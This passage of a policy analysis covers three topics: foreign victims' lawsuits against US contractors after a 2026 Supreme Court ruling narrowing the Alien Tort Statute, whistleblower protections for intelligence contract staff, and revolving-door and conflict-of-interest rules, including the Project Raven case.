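While CACI's appeal was pending, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case against the technology company Cisco. Followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government persecutes, alleged that Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped the government find and torture them. CACI Premier Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting Cisco.

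On June 23, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that judges may not create new causes of action under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett conceded that the Court in *Sosa* had expected a small class of modern claims, but concluded that "this class is a null set." She did not reconsider the assumption in *Sosa* that people can sue over Blackstone's three offenses.

Barrett's first main reason was that suits about international law can disrupt foreign policy, which is the business of Congress and the President. Her second was that creating a right to sue means weighing benefits and drawbacks, which Congress does better than judges, particularly since the Constitution gives Congress the power to define offenses against the law of nations. She added that Congress had already created a remedy for some victims in the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Under the Court's recent decisions,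 a single good reason to leave the matter to Congress is enough to stop courts from creating a right to sue.

The foreign policy argument is strong in Cisco's case, since a US court would have had to decide whether Chinese officials had tortured people. It fits CACI's case poorly, because the plaintiffs accused an American company of conspiring with American soldiers. Floyd thought that denying them a remedy posed the greater risk to foreign relations. But the argument about Congress's role applies equally to both companies, and under the Court's approach that argument was enough.

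It is more doubtful that Congress wanted this result. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) cites a House committee report on the 1991 act that said the older statute "should remain intact" for other claims. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in dissent that Congress had not amended the statute to undo *Sosa*. The blog also argues that the First Congress expected the common law to supply claims, so a ruling that leaves most of the statute unused is an odd way to respect its intentions. Barrett answered that judges in 1789 thought they were discovering existing law, while modern judges accept that they would be making it.

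### Were CACI's interrogators like pirates?

The Fourth Circuit asked both sides how *Cisco* affected the verdict. The plaintiffs replied that their claims corresponded to piracy, one of the three offenses that Barrett had left alone. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Supplemental Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2026) argued that CACI, like a pirate crew, had committed violence for profit, without any government's permission and outside any foreign country's jurisdiction. It cited Blackstone to show that people who conspired with pirates counted as pirates too. In March the Fourth Circuit had called CACI a modern-day pirate, though only when discussing whether the statute applied in Iraq.

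The brief's most interesting evidence concerned privateers, private ships that governments licensed to capture enemy vessels. They were the military contractors of their day. In 1776 the Continental Congress forbade privateers to torture captives and made those who broke its instructions liable for damages. Privateers also had to post a bond, which could cover damages for their misconduct. This shows that the founding generation did not think a government commission excused cruelty to prisoners. But privateers were liable for their conduct in capturing ships, and the plaintiffs needed to extend that liability to a prison on land.

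CACI Premier Technology answered that torture is not piracy, even if the two are alike. Its best argument relied on *Cisco*, in which the Supreme Court had ordered the dismissal of claims by plaintiffs who also alleged torture. If torture corresponded to piracy, the company argued, the Court should at least have considered whether Cisco could be liable for assisting it.

On August 28 the same three judges unanimously vacated their March decision and ordered the case dismissed. Their short opinion, the Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), does not discuss piracy. Quattlebaum did so in a separate opinion, giving five objections:

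1. The plaintiffs had never made a piracy claim.
2. *Cisco* does not allow claims that merely resemble piracy, and even conspiracy to commit piracy would not qualify.
3. Piracy means robbery at sea, and this case involved neither robbery nor the sea.
4. If torture counted as piracy, so would any modern human rights violation, and *Cisco* would have changed nothing.
5. The statute does not apply to conduct in Iraq.

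His fourth objection goes a little too far, because the plaintiffs relied on the unusual status of occupied Iraq, an argument that would not help most human rights victims. His second objection is much harder to answer, because the plaintiffs were asking judges to extend the statute by analogy, and *Cisco* stopped judges from doing that.

The three men announced on November 30 that they had asked the Supreme Court to reinstate the award, arguing that *Cisco* still permits cases like theirs (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict*, 2026). The Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case. Their chances look poor because they would need to persuade some of the six justices who decided *Cisco* to read it narrowly.

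### Salim v. Mitchell

Before *Cisco*, plaintiffs also used the Alien Tort Statute to bring the most successful lawsuit over the CIA's detention program. In October 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union sued Mitchell and Jessen in Spokane, Washington, on behalf of Suleiman Abdullah Salim, Mohamed Ahmed Ben Soud and the family of Gul Rahman, who had died in CIA custody. The plaintiffs alleged torture, cruel treatment, human experimentation and war crimes.

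Earlier suits had failed because judges accepted the government's claim that any trial would expose state secrets. These included the Jeppesen case and that of Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA had seized by mistake. By 2015, however, the Senate Intelligence Committee's published summary had named the prisoners and described their treatment and the psychologists' part in it, so the government could hardly claim that the subject was still secret. The government withheld some documents and testimony but did not ask the judge to dismiss the case.

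Judge Justin Quackenbush refused to dismiss the suit and, in August 2017, ruled that a jury should hear it. The two sides settled later that month, a few weeks before the trial was due to start. They kept the terms confidential, so the public doesn't know how much the plaintiffs received or whether the CIA's promise to cover legal costs extended to the settlement.

Official disclosure seems to have helped the plaintiffs in this case more than any change in the law did. A similar suit filed now would fail under *Cisco*, even with the same evidence, unless the plaintiffs found another cause of action.

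### What a foreign victim can still try

If an interrogator from a Virginia company beat a foreign prisoner at a US base abroad next year, the victim could consider several kinds of claim in a US court.

| Basis for the claim | Whom the victim could sue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Alien Tort Statute, with a claim based on international law | Nobody, in practice | *Cisco* excludes torture claims |
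| Torture Victim Protection Act | An individual torturer | The torturer must have acted under a foreign government's authority |
| Federal trafficking law | People and companies involved in forced labor or trafficking | A beating during questioning would not normally qualify |
| State or foreign injury law | The company and the interrogator | Time limits, contractor defenses and secrecy |

The Torture Victim Protection Act is nearly useless to foreign victims of US contractors. It allows suits only against individuals, not companies. It also requires the torturer to have acted under the actual or apparent authority "of any foreign nation." An American working for the CIA would normally fall outside it, though one who tortured a prisoner jointly with a foreign security service might not. Under *Cisco*, the act also does not cover people who merely aid and abet torture, although someone who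 orders it may still be liable. Barrett treated the act as Congress's alternative remedy, but it would not have helped the men at Abu Ghraib. Congress may have meant to spare people acting for the United States, but it could close the gap by extending the act to them and to companies.

The prisoner's best route is now injury law. *Hencely* ended the broad wartime protection from state injury claims, and its reasoning does not depend on the victim being American. The prisoner could sue for assault and accuse the company of negligent supervision. A Yearsley defense would require lawful orders, and in an earlier ruling in *Al Shimari*, Floyd wrote that not even the President could make torture lawful. A court would find it harder to judge harsh treatment that falls short of torture.

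Damages might be much lower under Virginia law, which caps punitive damages at $350,000. Floyd upheld the full award against CACI partly because the cap did not apply to federal claims. If the three men had won the same compensatory damages under Virginia law, each could have received at most $3.35 million instead of $14 million.

It is also uncertain which country's law would apply. Virginia courts usually use the law of the place where the injury happened, which could be a country that has agreed to protect US contractors. The trial judge relied on that kind of protection in 2013, and no appeals court has decided whether he was right.

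Lawyers still disagree about whether the Alien Tort Statute itself lets a foreigner bring an ordinary tort claim in federal court. The Falun Gong plaintiffs are trying this with claims of assault, battery and false imprisonment. They argue that *Cisco* stopped judges from creating new claims but did not remove their power to hear existing ones. Cisco replies that the Constitution does not let federal courts hear such state-law claims on this basis. Both sides filed briefs in the Ninth Circuit in September. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026) concludes that the plaintiffs are clearly right, though its writer had joined a brief supporting them. The question matters less to a foreigner suing only an American company, because federal courts can usually hear such a dispute anyway if more than $75,000 is at stake.

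A separate 2006 law may block some prisoners' lawsuits entirely. It bars foreigners whom the government has determined to be properly held enemy combatants from suing the United States "or its agents" over their detention or treatment. A contractor may argue that it was such an agent.

Many of the others are likely to fail because the deadline to sue has passed. The Torture Victim Protection Act allows ten years, but Virginia generally allows only two for personal injuries. Al Shimari was detained for about five years, longer than Virginia's limit. Judges sometimes extend a deadline for someone who could not have sued in time, but the rules vary by state, and a prisoner at a secret site may not learn which company employed his interrogator until long after his release. *Hencely* probably came too late for people abused in Iraq in 2003. The Fourth Circuit dismissed *Al Shimari* "without prejudice,"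 so the men can file a new suit on another basis, but the dismissal does not by itself restart Virginia's two-year period.

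## Protection for contractor staff who report wrongdoing

Victims of a secret program may never learn which company harmed them, so prosecutors, courts and Congress often depend on an insider to come forward. A contract worker who does so risks her job and her security clearance. Federal law protects contract workers who report wrongdoing, but those in intelligence get less protection than those elsewhere in government.

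### Authorized reports and leaks to the press

An authorized report goes to someone legally allowed to receive the information, such as an agency's inspector general or one of the two congressional intelligence committees. A worker can describe a classified program to them without making it public. Giving classified information to a newspaper can be a crime even if it reveals illegal conduct, and no whistleblower statute protects someone who does this.

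The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave employees and contract workers a way to report wrongdoing to the congressional intelligence committees, but no remedy for retaliation. They may take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. An urgent concern is a serious abuse or violation of law in a classified intelligence activity, and does not include disagreements over policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report seems credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the worker may contact the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and get instructions on how to do so securely.

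Officials can therefore block a report by failing to send the instructions. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a proposed remedy in section 306 of the bill, which would give inspectors general seven calendar days to provide security guidance after learning that a whistleblower intends to contact the committees. Section 608 would require agencies to notify the committees when they refer a current or former intelligence employee to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, which could help expose a referral made in revenge. The committee's summary of section 608 does not mention contractors, although its summary of a section on prediction markets does.

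### The general contractor statutes

Two very similar statutes protect most contract workers. Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code covers contracts with the Defense Department and NASA, and section 4712 of title 41 covers the rest of the government. A company may not fire, demote or otherwise punish an employee for reporting gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a violation of law connected with a federal contract or grant. The statutes also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The worker can report to any member of Congress, an inspector general, the Justice Department, an official who oversees the contract, or a company manager responsible for investigating misconduct, among others.

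A worker who suffers a reprisal complains to the agency's inspector general, who investigates. The agency head then decides the case and can order the company to reinstate the worker with back pay. If the agency head denies relief or takes too long, the worker can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury.

Neither statute protects an employee of an intelligence agency's contractor if her report relates to an intelligence agency's activities, or if she discovered the problem while providing services to such an agency. Suppose a company bills the Army for warehouse workers and the NSA for analysts who do not exist. A warehouse clerk fired for reporting the fraud can eventually sue the company under these statutes, but one of its analysts at the NSA cannot, even if her only evidence is an unclassified timesheet.

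A contractor employee who faces retaliation for reporting wrongdoing may have a claim under the False Claims Act, which protects people who try to stop fraud on the government and has no exclusion for intelligence work. But the act would not help her if she had reported illegal surveillance for which her company billed honestly.

The best argument for the exclusion is that a trial could expose secrets, because a jury may need to know what the worker reported. That is a problem in some cases, but judges have ways to protect classified evidence, and the exclusion also covers cases that would need no classified evidence.

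### Presidential Policy Directive 19 and the 2018 law

President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19 in October 2012. It forbids agencies to punish intelligence employees for using approved channels to report violations of law, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or dangers to the public. It also forbids them to revoke an employee's access to classified information in retaliation. An inspector general reviews an employee's complaint of retaliation, and the agency head decides what to do. The employee can then ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general. The panel can recommend a remedy but cannot order one, and the directive gives nobody a right to sue.

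The directive did little for contract staff. It did not stop a company from firing a worker who reported wrongdoing, and its references to "employees" left doubt about whether even its security clearance protections covered contract workers.

Congress enacted similar protections for intelligence employees in 2014 and extended them to contract staff in January 2018, in a law renewing the government's surveillance powers. A company may no longer punish a worker for lawfully reporting wrongdoing to an inspector general, the head of the agency, the Director of National Intelligence or the intelligence committees. An agency may not revoke the worker's clearance for such a report. The 2018 law also covers wrongdoing that doesn't involve a contract, so it suits a report of illegal surveillance better than the general statutes would.

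The weak point is enforcement, which Congress left to the President. In practice, the worker depends on the same inspectors general and agency heads. The 2018 law does not let her sue the company and, unlike the general statutes, does not expressly allow an agency head to order the company to rehire her.

| Protection | Contract staff covered | What they may report | Who decides | Can a court review it? |
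|---|---|---|---|---|
| General contractor statutes | Those outside intelligence work | Wrongdoing connected with a federal contract or grant, or a public danger | Agency head, after an inspector general investigates | Yes, with a jury if the worker sues |
| Presidential Policy Directive 19 | Unclear, and only for clearance decisions | Violations of law, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a public danger | Agency head; a panel can recommend a remedy | No |
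| 2018 law | Those in intelligence work | The same | Agency head; a panel can recommend a remedy | No |

### How losing a clearance can end a career

A contract worker can lose her career even if nobody dismisses her for speaking up. If the agency suspends her access to classified information, she can no longer do her job and the company can no longer bill for her time. If the company has no unclassified work for her, it can lay her off and truthfully say that she lacked the access her job required.

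Her case may stall once the company lets her go, because agencies normally decide on a contract worker's clearance only while an employer sponsors her. She has not lost the clearance for good, but to get it back she would need a new employer to sponsor her, and few companies want to wait months for someone whose file contains an unresolved security concern.

The courts are unlikely to help whistleblowers who lose their clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying one. The 2014 and 2018 laws let a whistleblower challenge a retaliatory clearance decision within the executive branch, but not in court.

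Agencies know more than judges about the risks of trusting someone with secrets, which is a good reason to leave clearance decisions to them. But that control also lets an official retaliate against a worker in a way that is hard to distinguish from ordinary caution. A worker who gathers evidence for a report may have opened files outside her normal duties, and an agency could honestly treat that as a security concern.

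Government employees can lose their clearances too, and often their jobs as a result. But the 2014 law called for policies that would, where practicable, let whistleblowers keep their "government employment status" during an appeal. A contract worker doesn't have that status, and her company has little reason to keep paying her when it can't assign her to cleared work.

### Snowden and the channels available in 2013

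In 2013, while working for Booz Allen, Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents that exposed the agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, among other programs. He has argued ever since that he had no safe way to object internally.

In written testimony to the European Parliament in 2014, Snowden said he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials and none had acted. He also said that, as an employee of a private company, he had no protection under US whistleblower laws. He has often cited Thomas Drake, an NSA official who complained through internal channels and to Congress about waste and illegal surveillance. Drake later talked to a reporter, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. Their case collapsed in 2011, and he pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanor.

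The House intelligence committee rejected Snowden's account in a 2016 report. It found no evidence that he had tried to raise concerns about surveillance with any oversight official. He had emailed the NSA's lawyers in April 2013, but only to ask whether executive orders could override statutes. The committee said that contractors regularly brought it complaints under the 1998 act and that Snowden could have done the same. It also concluded that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with programs affecting individual privacy.

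The committee was right that Snowden had an authorized channel. The 1998 act expressly covered people working for NSA contractors, so he could have gone to an inspector general and, if necessary, to the committees. No public document confirms that he made the reports he described, although a spoken complaint might leave no record.

Snowden was largely right that using the channel would have been risky. The 1998 act gave him no remedy if Booz Allen fired him. Presidential Policy Directive 19 did not prohibit a company from doing so, and agencies had until July 2013 to set up their procedures. The 2018 law did not yet exist.

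Snowden's claim to have had no protection at all goes a little too far. An older version of the defense contractor statute was still in force, and the exclusion for intelligence work did not take effect until July 1, 2013, a few weeks after the first newspaper stories. The older statute might have protected him, but only for reporting matters such as contract waste, a public danger or a violation of law related to a defense contract. An NSA surveillance program probably would not have qualified.

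Better protection might not have satisfied Snowden. A secret court had approved the telephone program and the intelligence committees knew about it, so an inspector general would probably have told him it was lawful. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the government had relied on did not authorize the program. Snowden's most persuasive argument is that the people who would have received his report had already accepted a mistaken reading of the law. But some members of the Senate committee were objecting to that reading at the time, and he never approached them. The argument also doesn't justify taking the many documents unrelated to Americans' privacy.

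### The Senate's bill to end the exclusion

On April 29, 2026, the Senate passed a bill to bring intelligence contractors under the general statutes. It passed a nearly identical bill, S. 4631, on May 21. The second bill corrected a paragraph number, which may be why the Senate voted again.

S. 4631, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would remove the intelligence exclusion from both statutes. It would replace "employee" with "protected individual," a term that also covers contractors themselves, former employees who reported before they left, and people working under personal services contracts. The definition awkwardly lists intelligence agencies as examples of contractors. The bill would also protect workers who refuse an order to break a law or rule related to a contract, and would prevent companies from using nondisclosure agreements to take away whistleblowers' rights.

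S. 4631 would also change the rules for reprisals requested by an official. At present, a company that punishes a worker at an official's request is generally liable, unless the official had the authority to make the request and gave the company no choice. In that case the worker may have no remedy against anyone. Senator Gary Peters, the bill's sponsor, told the Senate that such loopholes let officials retaliate "with absolutely no accountability," according to the Congressional Record for April 29. His bill states that no executive branch official has the authority to request a reprisal, which would remove the company's exception. It would also allow an agency head to propose discipline for the official.

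The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on July 20. It makes most of the same changes but still excludes intelligence contractors, as FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* points out. In a statement from House Oversight Democrats, *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026), Comer said contractors "deserve the same adequate protections federal employees have." The Congressional Record for July 20 shows no discussion of why intelligence contractors should be excluded.

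The House took up the Senate bill, S. 4631, on November 30. Members of both parties spoke for it, but a supporter objected that too few members were present, a routine way to get a recorded vote (Bureaucracy Times, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*, 2026). The House scheduled the vote for the next day and listed the bill "as amended" (Newsroom America, *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026). If the amendment replaces the bill's text with the House's July version, intelligence contractors will remain excluded, and the Senate will have to decide whether to accept the exclusion.

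Even the Senate's version would leave a large gap, because it does not make clearance decisions reviewable in court. If an agency revoked a whistleblower's clearance and her company then laid her off, the company could say it did so because she had lost access, not because of her report. She might persuade a jury otherwise if the company had asked the agency to revoke the clearance, but she would have a much harder time if the agency had acted alone.

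### When the company itself answers Congress

A November 20 executive order may make contractors more reluctant to share information with Congress. It requires a contractor that receives a congressional request to notify the White House and the contracting agency, and to follow their instructions about what to withhold. A contractor that does not comply risks losing its contracts or being debarred (Will, 2026, *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*). The administration argues that officials will stop sharing sensitive information with companies if they cannot count on confidentiality. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, calls the order "clearly unconstitutional."

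Tillipman also notes that whistleblower law does not protect a company from termination or debarment for complying with a congressional request. Companies might argue that the Senate's bill covers them because it calls contractors "protected individuals," but its remedies are designed mainly for workers punished by their employers. Answering a committee's questions also differs from reporting evidence of wrongdoing.

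The order concerns requests to companies, so it should not affect an analyst who contacts an intelligence committee on her own through the 1998 procedure. But a company that could lose its contracts for answering a committee has a strong reason to discourage its staff from talking to one.

### The same report by an employee and a contractor

Suppose an NSA employee and a contract analyst discover that their section is reading Americans' messages without a required court order, and both report it to the NSA's inspector general. Because these reports are authorized, the law forbids retaliation against either of them. If they suffer retaliation anyway, each must rely on an inspector general's investigation and the agency's response, because the intelligence whistleblower laws give neither of them a right to sue.

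A contract analyst is easier to remove than an NSA employee. The NSA need only ask her company to replace her, whereas to dismiss an employee it would have to give a reason, which an inspector general could examine. To prove a reprisal, the contract analyst would have to find out what the agency and the company said to each other, perhaps in a conversation that nobody wrote down.

If the analyst keeps her clearance, she can look for work with another contractor or at another agency, where the officials she reported have less influence. She can also sue her company for retaliation under the False Claims Act if the wrongdoing she reported included fraudulent billing.

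If the Senate's version of S. 4631 became law, she could also sue the company under the general statutes, provided she could show that the illegal surveillance was related to its contract. The employee would still have no comparable right to a jury trial against the NSA.

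## Movement of officials between agencies and contractors

An official who handles a complaint about a contractor may once have worked for that company, or may hope to work there later. Critics call this movement between government and its contractors the revolving door. A background paper for a 2011 Senate hearing, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Role of Intelligence Community Contractors Questioned* (2012), warned that past working relationships and the hope of a future job could influence decisions on both sides. It also mentioned people who left an intelligence agency and immediately returned as contractors to do the same job at greater expense.

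### Favors, influence and a shared outlook

People use the phrase "revolving door" for three mechanisms. An official may do a company a favor in the hope of a job. A former official may use friendships with old colleagues to help a new employer. Officials and contractors may also come to see the world the same way after years in each other's offices, so nobody has to bargain or ask for anything.

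| Mechanism | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Favors in hope of a job | Job talks while the official was making decisions about the company, or unusually good terms for the firm that later hired the official |
| Influence through former colleagues | Contacts with the old office after the move, followed by decisions it would not otherwise have made |
| Shared outlook | Officials with industry experience choosing contractors more often than similar officials without it, even when they have nothing to gain |

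Favors are the easiest of these to prosecute. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, pleaded guilty to a corruption felony and received nine months in prison for inflating the price of a $23.5 billion aircraft lease with Boeing, which later hired her. Researchers can also find favors by examining many decisions together. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) cites a study that found patent examiners were more likely to get jobs at firms to which they had granted more patents.

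A shared outlook is much harder to prove, because an official who favors contracting may simply be right. It is also legal, and ethics rules cannot prevent an official from sincerely agreeing with a former employer.

### Mike McConnell and James Clapper

Two Directors of National Intelligence had worked for Booz Allen Hamilton. One of them, Mike McConnell, ran the NSA from 1992 to 1996, according to New America's *J. Michael "Mike" McConnell*. He then retired from the Navy, joined Booz Allen and built up its intelligence and information security business, according to George Mason University's *Mike McConnell*. In 2007 he left to become Director of National Intelligence, with authority over the intelligence community that bought the company's services.

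McConnell was still in office, waiting for the Senate to confirm his successor, when Booz Allen announced in January 2009 that he would return to the company, according to Consulting Magazine's *NSA Director Rejoins Booz Allen* (2009). President Obama had offered him a seat on the president's intelligence advisory board. McConnell later became Booz Allen's vice chairman and led its intelligence and cyber business.

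McConnell's career made all three mechanisms possible, but it doesn't show that any of them operated. Showing a favor would require evidence that he steered a decision toward Booz Allen while hoping to return, and showing influence would require knowing whom he called after 2009 and what they did next. The evidence for a shared outlook is somewhat better. In a 2010 Washington Post article, McConnell wrote that the United States was losing a cyberwar and called for government and industry to work closely together on defenses of the kind Booz Allen sold. But he had worried about the security of government networks for years, and many people with no stake in the company agreed with him.

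James Clapper moved between government and industry several times. He ran the Defense Intelligence Agency until 1995, then spent six years in industry, including at Booz Allen and SRA International, another government contractor. In 2001 he returned to government to lead the National Imagery and Mapping Agency. He left in 2006, worked in industry and taught, and came back in 2007 as the Pentagon's top intelligence official. He was Director of National Intelligence from 2010 to 2017.

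At his 2010 confirmation hearing, Clapper told senators that his years as a contractor had helped him understand what contractors contributed. While he was director, ODNI told the Senate it was rebalancing toward fewer core contractors. That stated policy is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few years in industry turn an official into the industry's advocate.

### What former officials may not do

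Federal law mostly limits what former officials can do in their new jobs, and only occasionally which jobs they can take. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) sets out the main rules for people leaving the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

| Who | What they may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Any former executive branch employee | Represent someone else to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a substantial personal part | Life |
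| Any former executive branch employee | Do the same on a specific matter that was under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| Senior officials | Try to influence their former agency on someone else's behalf | One year |
| Officials in certain roles or decisions involving more than $10 million | Take pay from the contractor concerned | One year |
| Generals, admirals and equivalent civilians from the Defense Department | Lobby on the department's business, or help others do so | One or two years, depending on rank |

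The first three rules are criminal laws that strictly limit a former official's contact with the government but allow her to give a contractor a good deal of help that doesn't involve such contact. Suppose an NSA official manages a $5 million software contract and then joins the company that holds it. She can never speak for the company to the NSA about that contract. But she can tell the company how her old colleagues think, what worries them and which arguments persuade them, as long as she doesn't reveal nonpublic information. GAO confirms that a former official is allowed to help a contractor with a contract he used to administer.

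The pay ban is harder to get around, but it has an exception. An official who cannot work for one division of a company may be able to join another immediately if the second division doesn't make the same or a similar product.

A separate criminal law generally forbids current officials to take part in a specific matter that affects a company they are negotiating with for a job. For example, once McConnell began talking to Booz Allen about returning, the law would have barred him from ruling on one of its contracts.

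Most of these limits do not apply to contract staff, because the criminal rules on representation cover government officers and employees. A contract analyst who spent three years helping the NSA plan a purchase could join one of the bidders the next day and call the agency on its behalf. She still could not reveal secrets or other companies' bids, and her old employer might have made her sign a non-compete agreement. But she would not face the cooling-off period that applies to an official doing the same work.

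### Project Raven and work for foreign governments

Congress applied the same limits on work for foreign governments to contractors and employees. It tightened those limits after former American operatives helped the United Arab Emirates spy on people in an operation called Project Raven.

*Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) describes how Project Raven developed, relying partly on a Reuters investigation. In 2009 the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help it build an agency modeled on the NSA. The State Department licensed the work but forbade CyberPoint to target Americans. The company hired more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives, who at first helped the UAE hack members of the Islamic State. The targets later included journalists, human rights activists and other governments, and the project also collected some Americans' communications.

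In late 2015 the UAE moved the project to DarkMatter, an Emirati company. Some of the Americans quit. Three of those who stayed, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, helped DarkMatter buy and use "zero-click" tools, which can break into a phone without its owner touching anything. CyberPoint had warned them that they needed a new license, but they did not get one.

Prosecutors charged the three men with hacking and illegally exporting military services, but agreed in September 2021 to drop the charges after three years if the men met the conditions of the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. They had to pay $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000, based on their earnings at the Emirati company. They also promised never to seek a US security clearance or work for the UAE's security services again.

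The outcome was light for men who had ignored an explicit warning. Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, attribute it to problems of proof. If CyberPoint's staff had already been breaking the terms of their license, the defendants could have said they believed the later work was just as lawful. Many of their colleagues had done similar things, and prosecutors would have had difficulty explaining why they charged only three people.

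The law once required former intelligence staff only to report jobs with foreign governments, for up to two years after leaving, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*. In March 2022 Congress added a 30-month ban on such jobs and extended the reporting period to five years, as MalaysiaNow (2022) reported. Congress tightened the law again that December.

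The U.S. Code now permanently bars people who have held certain sensitive intelligence posts from security-related work for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. The ban still lasts 30 months for every other country. Former staff must report such work for as long as they do it, however long ago they left. Each agency decides which of its posts are sensitive enough to be covered. Anyone who breaks the rules can face up to five years in prison.

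This law expressly includes contractors in its definition of "employee." It also covers indirect work, so a former NSA analyst cannot avoid the ban by joining an American company that serves a foreign spy agency.

The agency's head can waive the ban for up to five years at a time if the work would not harm national security, but must tell Congress. ODNI's *Issuance of Intelligence Community Directive 712* (2023), which announced the rules for carrying out the law, notes that some foreign work may advance US security interests. Training an ally's cyber defenders could be an example. Because the UAE is not on the permanent list, an operative who left the NSA three years ago could now join a project like Project Raven without breaking the ban, though she would have to report the job, and the laws on hacking and exports would still apply.

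A bill now before the Senate, proposed by the Senate Intelligence Committee, would bar intelligence employees and contractors from betting in prediction markets on matters they know about from classified work. The ban would last until two years after they leave.

### Conflict-of-interest rules for firms and their staff

A company can have a conflict of interest even if nobody changes jobs. It might help an agency write the requirements for a surveillance system and then bid to build it, or evaluate its own product for the agency. The purchasing rules call these organizational conflicts of interest and tell contracting officers to avoid or reduce them, for instance by barring a company that wrote the requirements from bidding. James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen's contract to evaluate their own interrogation techniques created a clear conflict of this kind.

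Congress passed a law in 2022 to improve these rules, and the FAR Council proposed changes in January 2025. According to Schwabe (2025), the council left those changes out when it rewrote the ethics part of the rulebook that September, saying it would deal with them separately.

The rewrite kept a rule on personal conflicts of interest among contractors' employees, but it covers only those who help an agency buy things, or perform "acquisition functions closely associated with" inherently governmental ones. Their company must collect a statement of each worker's financial interests, keep anyone with a serious conflict off the task, and forbid staff to profit from nonpublic information.

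For example, two contract workers at one agency might both own shares in a company that makes missile defenses. One helps the agency compare bids for radar equipment, while the other drafts assessments of a foreign missile program. If the company is among the bidders, the first worker must disclose her shares and will probably have to leave the task. The rule doesn't require the second worker to disclose anything, although an alarming assessment could be worth far more to the company than a single radar contract.

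This rule does not cover contract analysts unless they also help with purchasing, though an agency can write stricter terms into a contract. Government analysts are subject to the criminal law on financial conflicts, but it covers only matters focused on specific parties or on a small, identifiable group, so it might not apply to a general assessment of a missile program. But government analysts may have to disclose their finances to their agency, which gives someone a chance to notice a conflict.

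### Counting former officials

GAO counted former defense officials at large contractors by matching the Pentagon's records of everyone who left between 2014 and 2019 against tax data and the companies' own lists. In 2019, 14 large contractors employed 1,718 people who had been senior officials or had worked in acquisition (purchasing). Of these, 102 had been generals, admirals or senior civilians, and the rest had been mid-ranking officers and civilians, such as program managers and contracting officers.

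Weapons makers employed most of the former senior and acquisition officials at the 14 companies, with Raytheon first at 315. These officials made up about 0.11 percent of the companies' workforces. By GAO's figures, about 1.7 percent of the senior and acquisition officials who left government had gone to these companies, compared with 2.5 percent of everyone else who left. Many senior officials were probably retiring for good, but the comparison does not suggest that officials generally moved from acquisition jobs to contractors in large numbers.

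According to a summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine, GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) found that in 2006, 52 contractors employed 2,435 former officials whose new work was subject to restrictions. At least 422 of them could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine could have worked on contracts they had once overseen. GAO did not conclude that any of them had broken the law.

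*Brass Parachutes*, a report by the Project On Government Oversight, found that the top 20 defense contractors made 645 hires in 2018 of former defense officials, members of Congress and congressional staff as lobbyists, directors or senior executives. Nearly 90 percent became registered lobbyists. This count is a better measure of influence than GAO's, since a lobbyist's job is to contact officials, while a former program manager now at Raytheon may work on testing radar.

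These counts can't show that a contract went to the wrong company or cost too much. A low count doesn't rule out wrongdoing either, because one well-placed vice president can matter more than 300 engineers. The counts are also of little use for studying intelligence contracting in particular, because neither Booz Allen nor CACI was among GAO's 14 companies.

Recorded violations don't reliably show how common violations are, either. GAO knew of only a handful by former defense personnel in a decade. In one, a Pentagon product manager worked on a large cloud computing contract while secretly negotiating for a job with Amazon. The inspector general referred the case to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute. The inspector general's office doesn't track how many such allegations it receives, and companies often don't know which of their employees are former officials. Ten contractors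 reported employing 816 former officials who might be subject to the rules, while GAO's records showed 1,149 at the same companies.

### Measuring the effect on contracts

Emery and Faccio tried to measure what happens to contracts when a company hires a former official. They followed 420,153 people in top corporate jobs at 12,869 firms from 2000 to 2018 and identified those who had worked at any of 187 federal agencies. More than half of the firms had at least one such former official.

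They then compared each firm's contracts with each agency before and after the firm hired someone who had left that agency within the previous two years. To isolate changes in the dealings between one firm and one agency, they controlled for years when a firm did well with every agency and for increases in an agency's spending across an industry.

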